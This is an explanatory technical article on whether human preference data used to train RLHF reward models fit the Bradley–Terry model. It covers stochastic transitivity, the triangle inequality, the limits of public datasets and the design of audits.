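# Testing whether preference data fit the Bradley–Terry model behind a reward model

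## What a Bradley–Terry reward model assumes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each response to a prompt a single number, its reward. Developers of language models use rewards as a substitute for human judgment, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every response a model writes during training. They train the reward model on records of which of two responses people preferred, then train or steer a language model towards responses with high rewards. The usual method for turning these comparisons into rewards is based on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has one hidden score, and that the difference between two responses' scores determines the odds that people prefer one to the other. Real preferences may not fit this assumption, and developers can partly test whether they do by using the same preference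 records.

### From comparisons to a policy

A record of preference data contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from the PRISM dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey. The prompt asks who the South African president is, and one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The label records only that preference, so we can't tell from it whether the annotator cared about accuracy, caution or length.

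Annotators compare responses because comparing is easier than writing a good response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of such comparisons, OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors ranked language model outputs for about 33,000 training prompts. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each ranking covered four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

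To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number, the reward, for the whole prompt and response. They use the reward in one of two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, most famously with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers train the language model, now called the policy, to earn higher rewards. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. Developers usually also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, since a policy that drifts too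 far can produce responses that score well only because the reward model is flawed.

### The formula and its loss

Write p(A,B) for the preference probability: the chance, over annotators and occasions, that someone prefers response A to response B for a given prompt. Write r(A) for the score of A. The Bradley–Terry model is

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The function on the right is the link function, which turns a score difference into a probability. Here it is the logistic function, so the log-odds of preferring A, log[p(A,B) / (1 − p(A,B))], equal r(A) − r(B). A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%. A difference of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)), or about 70%, and doubling the difference to 1.7 gives about 85%.

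Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log p(chosen, rejected)

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose response A over response B. If the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B, the loss is 0.36 for each of the 70 and 1.21 for each of the 30, an average of 0.61. A gap of zero would raise the average to 0.69, and an overconfident gap of 2 would raise it to 0.73. The average is lowest when the gap matches the log-odds in the data, so with enough labels per pair this loss recovers preference probabilities as well as winners.

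Liu and colleagues note that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data, so a Bradley–Terry reward model cannot recover the level of the scores. If A scores 2.10 and B scores 1.25, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 0.85 and does not change the probability or the loss. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not mean that the first response is better. This does not affect either use of the reward model. Best-of-N picks the same response whatever the constant, and in reinforcement learning the constant changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is unchanged.

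The Bradley–Terry formula is restrictive because it requires log-odds to add across comparisons. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under the formula they must prefer A to C 84.5% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1.7. Ten responses to one prompt have 45 preference probabilities, and Bradley–Terry determines all of them with nine free parameters.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model would hold. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator sees that score plus a personal bias and picks whichever response comes out higher. The difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, which happens if every bias is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. If the difference follows a Gaussian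 distribution instead, the result is a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley–Terry therefore assumes both that a common score exists and that the differences in bias are logistic, and either assumption can fail while the other holds.

### Four sources of error

A reward model can go wrong because no single set of scores fits the preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces preference cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. For example, an annotator might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone, and C over A for brevity. No scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) argues more generally that a scalar reward imposes a total ordering that human judgments may not have.

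A group's preferences can form a cycle even when every individual's preferences are consistent. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, describe an example from the Marquis de Condorcet. One third of people rank the options A, B, C; one third rank them B, C, A; and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so these majority preferences don't give the group a ranking.

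AI annotators can also make cyclic choices. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) had 20 language models choose between gambles from experiments known to produce cycles in people, and many of the models systematically violated transitivity. Choosing between gambles is quite different from judging text, so we can infer little from this result about how common cycles are in AI-labelled preference data.

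A score may also exist but the link function may be wrong. The logistic and Gaussian links differ only slightly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and the Gaussian link predicts 85.3%. If both rates are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%. Other departures from the logistic link are larger. For example, if annotators click at random on one comparison in five, even the best response can't win more than 90% of the time, whereas the logistic link allows win rates arbitrarily close to 100%.

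A wrong link function distorts the gaps between scores but can leave their order intact. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so its scores need to be right only up to a monotonic transformation. That is enough for best-of-N, but reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the gaps, because it weighs each gain in reward against the drift it requires.

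Disagreement between annotators can produce either of these errors. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models a population in which each annotator follows Bradley–Terry with their own reward function. Suppose half the annotators score A 2 points above B and score B and C equally, while the other half score A and B equally and score B 2 points above C. Together, they prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% and A to C 88%. Given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry would require 83% for A over C. A different link function could still fit all three rates with one score per response, but no increasing link could fit the preferences of Condorcet's three groups.

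Cycles, annotators with irreconcilable preferences, and a wrong link function are all cases of misspecification, meaning that no choice of scores in the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the true preference probabilities. More data does not fix this. Training still returns a score for every response, but the scores can only approximate those probabilities.

The assumption can also hold while the reward model is poor, because the network or the data are too limited. Sun and colleagues compare preference data with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous language models, and where 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The network therefore has to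 generalize from similar text, and training is not guaranteed to find the best network. The loss on a labelled pair also keeps falling as the gap between its two scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once to limit this overfitting. More labels and a better network help with these problems, but not with misspecification.

Finally, annotators can consistently prefer the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose annotators' preferences give an answer 0.65 points for being true and 1.5 for sounding sure. A confident false answer then scores 0.85 higher than a hesitant true one, and 70% of annotators choose it. These labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. A reward model that learned them perfectly would be well calibrated and as accurate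 as the labels allow, but it would still score the worse answer higher.

No check on preference labels can detect this, because the preference probabilities are the same whether confidence is a real merit or a bias. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a fact-check. Lambert warns in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that biases of this kind pass straight from the data into the model. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

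### Conditions on three responses

Bradley–Terry constrains the preferences among three responses to the same prompt, and anyone with enough labels per pair can check these constraints without fitting a reward model.

Weak stochastic transitivity is ordinary transitivity applied to majorities. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then p(A,C) must be at least 1/2 too. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C). *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies an intermediate condition, which requires p(A,C) to exceed the smaller of the two or all three to be equal.

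The triangle inequality comes from a different line of thought. It requires

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

for every choice and order of three responses. Any mixture of consistent rankings satisfies it, whether the rankings belong to different annotators or to one annotator on different occasions. The reason is short. Everyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. If 80% rank A above B and 70% rank B above C, at least half must do both, so at least half must prefer A to C.

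The table shows what each condition requires of the third probability in two cases. The first is the example He and Natenzon use.

| Condition | p(A,C) if p(A,B) = 0.6 and p(B,C) = 0.8 | p(A,C) if both are 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | at least 0.4 | at least 0.8 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | above 0.6 | at least 0.9 |
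| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 | at least 0.9 |
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 0.857 | exactly 0.988 |

Bradley–Terry implies all the conditions above it, as does any model that gives each response one score and uses an increasing link to convert score gaps into preference probabilities. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. Because the link is increasing, the probability of preferring A to C is at least as high as that of preferring A to B or B to C. This property is strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the moderate and weak forms and the triangle inequality.

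A mixture of consistent rankings guarantees the triangle inequality but not weak stochastic transitivity. Condorcet's groups satisfy the first, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, but violate the second. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. Bradley–Terry satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and is also a mixture of consistent rankings, because with Gumbel noise every draw of the noisy scores is a ranking. For up to five responses, the triangle inequalities are the only conditions a mixture has to satisfy; Regenwetter and colleagues note that larger sets bring further conditions.

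These implications run in one direction only. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) construct preferences over four cars that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but that no choice of scores and link function can produce. Buyers always take the car with much better fuel economy, and otherwise decide on comfort. They prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with 5/8, car 1 to car 3 with 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 always. If each car had one score, the first two probabilities would mean that the gap in scores between cars 1 and 2 exceeds the gap between cars 3 and 4. It follows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 would exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4, but buyers prefer car 1 to car 3 only 7/8 of the time and car 2 to car 4 always. Two attributes are enough to rule out a single score without creating a cycle,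 and responses to a prompt differ in many more than two.

Researchers disagree about how often real choices satisfy strong transitivity. Shah and colleagues quote experimenters who rejected every parametric model they tried but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), however, calls the condition very demanding and says that numerous experiments have refuted it. Neither conclusion comes from comparisons of language-model responses, so neither is a good reason to skip the test on a new dataset.

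If weak or strong transitivity clearly fails, no single score with an increasing link fits the data, and for a reward model it makes no difference whether the cause is confused individuals or a divided group. Regenwetter and colleagues object to treating a failure of weak transitivity as proof that individuals are irrational, and Condorcet's example supports their objection. A clear failure of the triangle inequality, however, does point to inconsistency within annotators or occasions. Passing is weaker evidence for every condition. The cars pass, and a small dataset may pass only because it has too few labels to show a violation. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, stresses that failing to reject transitivity gives no affirmative evidence for it.

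| Check | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Weak and strong stochastic transitivity | No single score |
| Triangle inequality | No single score, with inconsistency inside annotators or occasions |
| Fit of one score per response | No single score; wrong link |
| Calibration of predicted probabilities | Wrong link; limited network or data |
| Accuracy against the accuracy ceiling | Limited network or data; no single score |
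| Benchmark scores | Limited network or data; wrong preferences, if the benchmark has independently verified answers |
| Quality of the trained policy, judged independently | Any of the four, without identifying which |

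## Whether a preference dataset can be tested at all

A dataset can test the Bradley–Terry model only if the model could fail to fit it. Most public preference datasets have one pair of responses per prompt, and Bradley–Terry can reproduce any preference probabilities on such data. The first step is therefore to check which responses annotators compared, how many votes each pair received, and whether anyone derived, merged or discarded labels afterwards.

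### Counting the constraints

Draw each response to a prompt as a point, and draw a line between two points if annotators compared them. Since Bradley–Terry makes the log-odds on each line a difference of two scores, they cancel around any closed loop. For a triangle, this means

log-odds(A,B) + log-odds(B,C) + log-odds(C,A) = 0

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the converse also holds: if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores reproduces all the preference probabilities exactly. The number of independent constraints is therefore the number of independent loops:

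constraints = lines − points + connected pieces

The number of constraints the Bradley–Terry model places on the data equals the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus the number of connected pieces. A connected piece is a set of responses linked by comparisons, directly or through other responses. One pair gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 constraints. A chain, with A compared to B and B to C, gives 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Comparing A to C as well makes a triangle and gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 constraint, which is that the log-odds around the triangle sum to zero. Four responses compared in all six pairs give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. They form four triangles, but if the log-odds sum to zero around three of them, they also sum to zero around the fourth.

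Adding prompts doesn't make the model testable if each prompt has only one pair of responses. Ten thousand such prompts have 10,000 lines, 20,000 points and 10,000 connected pieces, so the number of constraints is still 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0. The model can fit every pair exactly by setting its score gap equal to the log-odds, because no other comparison restricts that gap.

Even heavy label corruption can go unnoticed in a dataset whose pairs share no responses. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, with predicted probabilities closer to 50%. Like random clicking, flipping labels caps win rates, here at 70%, which breaks Bradley–Terry. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 98.8% of the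 time, which fits the model. After flipping, these rates become 66%, 66% and 70%, but Bradley–Terry would now require 79% for the third. Detecting this mismatch requires comparisons among all three responses, which a dataset of separate pairs doesn't contain.

Even when pairs share no responses, a reward model may fit them poorly because its network or data are limited, so a poor fit doesn't refute Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues warn that the classical theory, developed for repeated matches between the same players, does not carry over directly to a single network that scores every response.

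### Why each pair needs several votes

The Bradley–Terry constraints apply to preference probabilities, and a single vote on a pair doesn't provide that pair's probability. The observed frequency is either 0 or 1, which *ResponseRank* (2025) calls a degenerate label, so the log-odds are infinite.

A cycle among single votes can arise by chance, so we can't treat each one as a violation of Bradley–Terry. Suppose annotators vote once on each pair among three responses, A, B and C. If they choose at random, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so 25% of such triples will show one on average. If preferences instead follow Bradley–Terry with A preferred to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 84.5%, about 15% will.

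Pooling votes over prompts is one way around the shortage of votes. Xing pools 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, treating the language models as the points instead of their responses. Xing removes ties, which were 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This leaves 32 models and 74 compared pairs in one connected graph, which gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 constraints. The individual responses would have given essentially none.

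Pooling also changes the hypothesis from one score per response to one score per model across all prompts. The new hypothesis can be false even when the original is true. Suppose the two reward functions in the earlier example each apply to half the prompts, rather than to different annotators. The pooled votes depart from Bradley–Terry in the same way, even though a reward model could fit every prompt perfectly. Xing found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would explain, but acknowledges that pooling over prompts and annotators can create it.

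### Data that are transitive by construction

A dataset can have loops and still be unable to fail the test, most often because developers derived the pairs from ratings of single responses. If an annotator rates A 5, B 4 and C 2, the derived preferences put A above B, B above C and A above C. Preferences derived this way can't form a cycle because numbers are ordered. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt, and developers turn the ratings into pairs. The six pairs nominally have three constraints, but they would look transitive even if GPT-4's direct choices between responses contained many cycles.

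The same problem arises when reward models serve as annotators. For one of its datasets, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has several reward models score each response and counts a vote from each model for the response it scores higher. Each model's votes then follow a consistent ranking, so the pooled votes can't violate the triangle inequality.

Ratings also miss some preferences. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset rated two responses and then compared them directly. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

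Full rankings have the same defect as ratings. An annotator who ranks four responses, as InstructGPT's contractors did, produces six pairs that are always consistent with one another. Rankings from many annotators can still violate weak stochastic transitivity or Bradley–Terry, but not the triangle inequality.

Picking one favourite from several responses is even less informative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators chose the best of four responses. At least 10 people judged the same four responses on each of 2,582 prompts. Even with this many repeated judgements, counting each choice as a win over the three rejected responses produces pairs that pass a Bradley–Terry test whatever the annotators thought. Suppose that of 20 people, 8 choose A, 6 choose B, 4 choose C and 2 choose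 D. The odds are then 8:6 for A over B, 6:4 for B over C, and 8:4 for A over C. These multiply exactly as Bradley–Terry requires, and so would any other counts, because the odds for each pair are the ratio of two totals.

### What collection and filtering remove

Standard Bradley–Terry training does not allow for ties. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, for which annotators recorded four strengths of preference. Training merged the two strongest and discarded the rest. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also leaves out ties and the weakest preferences.

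Discarding ties can make consistent annotators look inconsistent. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A. Each reports a preference only between their first and last choices and calls the other pairs ties. If the ties are discarded, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A in every remaining vote. The triangle inequality then appears to fail by the largest possible margin, since 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is within the limit. But half votes pull probabilities towards 50%, which can distort a Bradley–Terry fit, so it is best to run each check both with ties discarded and with ties counted as half votes.

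Filtering out disagreement does more damage, because a preference probability lies between 0 and 1 only when annotators sometimes disagree. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five votes per pair and used the three most similar. It removed the 10% of tasks where even those three were too far apart, and also excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to no preference. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), rose from 0.49 to 0.88. If 70% of annotators prefer A and five annotators cast simple two-way votes, the three most similar votes always agree, so every pair looks unanimous and A wins 84% of the time instead of 70%.

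*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) follows much the same procedure for a newer dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) releases the individual annotations for the older HelpSteer2 ratings, including high-disagreement samples that the original release left out. That version is the better choice for testing preference probabilities.

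Annotator identities show who judged which pair and whether a cycle comes from individuals or from a divided group. Suppose Condorcet's first group judges only A against B, the second only B against C, and the third only C against A. The votes on each pair are then unanimous and form a cycle, although every annotator has a consistent ranking. HH-RLHF's public labels don't identify annotators, and about 20 workers supplied some 80% of its data.

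The order in which annotators read the responses can also create a cycle. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. If annotators do favour what they read last, and we show them three equally good responses as A then B, B then C, and C then A, the second response wins about 53% of decided votes in each pair. This gives a weak cycle that has nothing to do with the responses themselves. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite much larger position biases, between 25% and 75%, for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. Nobody can correct for order in a file that records only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

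### What public datasets keep

MultiPref has the best vote records of the widely used datasets. According to *ResponseRank*, it has 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, with four votes per pair, and it records ties, annotators and the time they took. But it averages just under two pairs per prompt, and a loop of preferences needs at least three pairs on the same prompt.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) comes closest to what a test needs, with 25 votes on each of 10 pairs for each of 50 prompts. Whether its data can test Bradley–Terry depends on how the pairs overlap. If they are all the pairs among five responses, the model places 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 constraints on each prompt's win probabilities, but if no two pairs share a response, it places none.

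| Dataset | Compared pairs per prompt | Votes per pair, and what remains of them | Source of the preference | Usable constraints per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1 | 1; annotator not identified | Direct choice; weakest preferences removed | 0 |
| UltraFeedback | 6, from four responses | 1, from GPT-4 | Derived from ratings | 0; transitive by construction |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 | 3–5; individual ratings in a later release | Derived from ratings | 0 |
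| HelpSteer2-Preference | 1 | 3–5; three most similar averaged | Direct choice, no ties | 0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 1 | 3–5; three most similar averaged | Direct choice, no ties | 0 |
| MultiPref | About 2 | 4; annotator identified | Direct choice, ties allowed | 0 where there are two pairs |
| Chatbot Arena, 57,477 votes | 1 | 1; voter not identified | Direct choice, ties allowed | 0; 43 in total if pooled by model |
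| Community Alignment (2025) | 6, from four responses | At least 10 people on 2,582 prompts; annotator identified | Derived from one choice among four | 0; fits Bradley–Terry by construction |
| *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) | 10 | 25 | Direct choice, ties allowed | 0 to 6, depending on overlap |

Datasets with repeated votes but no loops, such as MultiPref, can't show whether one score per response fits the votes, but they are still useful for checking calibration and estimating the accuracy ceiling.

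### Designing an audit sample

A developer who wants to test Bradley–Terry on their own kind of data will usually have to collect a new sample. A reasonable design is to take 300 prompts from the training distribution, with four responses to each, and have annotators compare all six pairs per prompt. That gives 1,800 pairs and 900 constraints. Three responses per prompt would give 900 pairs and 300 constraints, so adding the fourth doubles the pairs but triples the constraints.

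The responses need to differ. If all four are nearly identical, every preference probability is about 50%, every log-odds is about zero, and the data fit the model without testing it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four responses sampled independently from one model often all expressed similar values, and that asking it for four responses with diverse values gave more variety. However, deliberately varied responses may produce more violations than ordinary training data. It is sensible to sample most responses as for training and to report results for a deliberately varied subset separately.

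Annotators should come from the same pool and follow the same instructions as for the training data. They should choose directly between two responses, with no tie option, and say separately how strong the preference is. Each pair should appear equally often in each order, and the file should record the order, the annotator and the time. Ideally, everyone assigned to a prompt judges all six pairs of its four responses, so that cycles in one person's choices are visible. These pairs should be spread over several sessions and mixed with pairs from other prompts, since someone who sees all six in a row may rank the four responses and answer from memory.

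Suppose 20 different people judge each pair, which comes to 36,000 votes. The number needed depends on how small a violation the test has to detect. The same annotators should repeat about 10% of their judgments some days later without seeing their first answers, which adds 3,600. Without these repeats, we can't separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person, which can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if each person chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the responses being compared differed in how they used remembered information about the user, so the figure may not carry over to other tasks.

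The audit would need 39,600 votes, about as many as the 41,844 in MultiPref, an existing public dataset with four votes on each of 10,461 pairs, but arranged differently. At an assumed two minutes per vote, it would take 1,320 hours and cost roughly $37,000 to $119,000 at the $28 to $90 an hour that Community Alignment paid. Long responses would cost far more because they take longer to compare. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) suggest 10 to 15 minutes for each pair of research reports, which would bring the total to between 6,600 and 9,900 hours. A smaller audit, with 200 prompts, three responses each and the same numbers of votes and repeats, would need 13,200 votes, or 440 hours at two minutes each.

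If an AI model labelled the training data, the audit should use that model as the annotator, which also makes the votes much cheaper. The developer must keep the model's sampling random, because otherwise it may give the same answer 20 times, which is no more informative than a single vote.

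## Testing transitivity and the triangle inequality

To test the conditions on three responses, we estimate the three pairwise probabilities for each triple and check whether they satisfy each condition. We then compare the number of failures with the number expected from sampling noise alone.

### Checking one triple

Transitivity tests use three responses to the same prompt. For each pair, let p(X,Y) be the share of votes that prefer X to Y. We can label the responses A, B and C so that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Weak transitivity then requires p(A,C) to be at least 1/2, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

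The triangle inequality must hold for every order of the three responses. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, uses a compact form that covers all the orders at once:

1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The last term is p(C,A), not p(A,C), so the sum goes around the loop in one direction. The table shows the checks applied to four triples.

| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Sum around the loop | Triangle inequality |
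|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.845 | Holds | Holds | 1.555 | Holds |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.55 | Holds | Fails | 1.85 | Holds |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Fails | Fails | 2 | Holds, at the limit |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Holds | Fails | 2.1 | Fails |

If A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.845, the three probabilities follow Bradley–Terry and pass every test. If the third probability is 0.55 instead, A beats C too rarely to fit any model that gives each response a single score and uses an increasing link function. Annotators who each have a consistent ranking could still produce those numbers: 55% might rank the responses A, B, C, with 15% each choosing B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A.

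If p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the majority preferences form Condorcet's cycle, as when three voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the majorities rank A first and C last, but p(A,C) is below 0.8, the minimum possible when every annotator ranks the three consistently.

### How many failures chance produces

If A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.845, about 15% of such triples form a cycle when each pair gets one vote. Half of these cycles run A over B, B over C, C over A (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6%), and half run the other way (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, also 7.6%). The two directions are always equally likely under Bradley–Terry, which is the product rule that the next section uses. Because cycles occur even when the model is exactly right, a raw count of them doesn't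 show whether the model fits.

More votes per pair reduce the share of cycles when the probabilities are far from 50%. If we take the majority of five votes on each pair, the share falls to 4.6%, and with 20 votes it is below 0.1%. But if the responses are equally good, so that all three probabilities are 50%, a quarter of triples will have cyclic majorities with any odd number of votes per pair. Near-identical responses can therefore produce many meaningless cycles in a dataset.

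Strong transitivity is more sensitive to noise because it compares estimates with one another. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.845 for A over C. With 20 votes per pair, the estimate for A over C falls below at least one of the other two about 16% of the time. An audit of 200 prompts with three responses each would then show about 32 violations by chance. Anything from 22 to 43 would be unremarkable, but 50 would be evidence against the model.

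Real triples have different probabilities, so the expected number has to come from a simulation:

1. Count the violations in the data.
2. Fit one Bradley–Terry score per response, separately for each prompt.
3. Generate artificial votes from the fitted probabilities, with the same pairs and the same number of votes on each.
4. Count the violations in the artificial votes, and repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
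5. Report the observed count beside the range of simulated counts. The p-value is the share of simulations with at least as many violations as the data.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows much the same procedure for language models' choices between films. It compares the share of cyclic triples with two simulations, one in which a fair coin decides every comparison and one based on fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. Having more cycles than the second simulation is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The coin is a weaker test that almost any annotator would pass, since having fewer cycles than it produces shows only that the choices aren't random.

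When there are few votes, the simulation can make the real data seem to fit the model worse than they do. Noise in the votes spreads the fitted scores further apart than the true ones, so the simulated data contain too few violations. To measure this error, a developer can run the whole procedure on votes generated from known scores and see how often it rejects a true model.

The simulated votes should also match how annotators were assigned to pairs. Suppose three people find three responses equally good. If each person ranks all three at random, their majority votes form a cycle 5.6% of the time. If different people vote on each pair, a cycle forms 25% of the time. When the same people judge every pair from a stable ranking, a simulation that draws every vote independently will therefore produce too many cycles, which could hide a real excess in the data.

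### A theorem about cycles in panels

Sampling noise also explains a theorem that seems to rule out reward models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) first proves that, if there are no ties, a set of rewards can agree with every majority preference if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. It then proves that cycles are almost certain when a prompt has many responses.

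In the theorem, at least three annotators each rank n responses. Every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from those left, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, then

probability of at least one majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the bounds and the number of annotators. For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide annotators among the six rankings produce a cycle.

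They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the population in the theorem fits Bradley–Terry perfectly. In this ranking process, the chance that an annotator places A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The cycles appear only in the majorities of a finite panel. As the number of responses grows, so does the number of triples and near-ties, and a fixed panel will get some of them wrong. If all the weights differ, a large enough panel removes the cycles.

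The theorem is therefore a good reason not to train on three people's majority votes as if they were the population's preferences, but it isn't evidence that the population's preferences are cyclic.

### How many votes a verdict on one triple needs

Twenty votes per pair are enough to compare totals across hundreds of triples, but rarely enough to draw a conclusion about a single triple. Establishing Condorcet's cycle with a one-sided 5% test on each pair requires all three majorities to have at least 15 of the 20 votes. If each majority's true probability is 2/3, this happens only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of establishing the cycle requires about 80 votes per pair.

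Testing the triangle inequality takes even more votes. For preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the sum around the loop exceeds its limit by 0.1. With 20 votes per pair, the standard error of that sum is 0.14, so the excess is well within sampling error. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 240 votes per pair.

A developer may instead want to confirm that transitivity holds. Toyoda provides a test for this by reversing the usual null hypothesis. The test assumes that weak transitivity fails, and rejecting that assumption is evidence that it holds. Take the estimates of p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A), each from n votes. In a cycle all three lie on the same side of 1/2. Moving an estimate x to 1/2 has a cost of

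2n × [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x)]

The test statistic is the smaller of two totals: the loss of fit from raising every estimate below 1/2 to 1/2, and the loss of fit from lowering every estimate above 1/2 to 1/2. A value above 4.23 confirms weak transitivity at the 5% level.

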